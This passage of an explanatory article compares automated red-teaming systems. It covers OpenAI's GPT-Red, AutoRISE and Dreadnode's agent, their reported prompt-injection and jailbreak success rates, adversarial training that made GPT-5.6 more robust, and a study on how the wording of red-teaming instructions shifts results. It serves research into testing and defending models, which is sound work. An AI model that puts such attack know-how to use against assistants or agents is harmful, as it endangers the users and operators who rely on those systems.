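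A trained attacker can write new attacks for each new model, which may justify the expense for a developer. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the copied competition then fell below 4%. OpenAI also reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In Wallace and colleagues' smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker also became more robust than those trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts.

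The protection was weaker against attacks that differed from those in GPT-5.6's training. When Wallace and colleagues withheld whole groups of tasks and the strongest of GPT-Red's attacks from training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attempts, depending on the group. Scoring errors may account for some of the failures. GPT-5.6 isn't a neutral test of how GPT-Red performs on a new target, since it had already learned from GPT-Red.

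### No shared test

The headline figures for the four main systems come from different targets, goals and definitions of success.

| System | Target | What counts as a success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | A scenario in which an injection achieves its goal | 84% |
| Padmakumar and colleagues' model, on new goals | Two small open-weight models | A response that a detector flags | 29.4% |
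| AutoRISE, Standard set | Five models not used in the search | A response that at least two of three judges call harmful | 40.0% |
| Dreadnode's agent | Llama Scout | A "finding" on the company's platform | 85% |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the systems. GPT-Red's 84% comes from new scenarios with a fairly recent model, while Dreadnode's 85% comes from an easy target and lenient counting.

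The wording of red-teaming instructions can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model, method and judge, changing only the instructions describing what to look for. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to higher success rates than those in between. A difference between two studies' results may therefore come partly from how each team described the task.

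Comparisons within each study are more useful. Specialist training made both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B better attackers, by a wide margin on familiar kinds of goal and by less on unfamiliar ones. A general agent that could rewrite its whole strategy did better than one limited to a library. But none of these studies tests a trained attacker and an AutoRISE-style search on the same targets, so it is unknown which would find more weaknesses for the same money.

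A fair comparison would give specialist and general attackers the same new target models, goals, number of queries and judge, with people checking a sample of the judge's verdicts. It would count the distinct weaknesses each attacker finds as well as its successful attacks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so only OpenAI could include it. Outside researchers could start with a model trained by Padmakumar and colleagues' method and a coding agent like the one in AutoRISE, since neither requires access to a company's private attacker.
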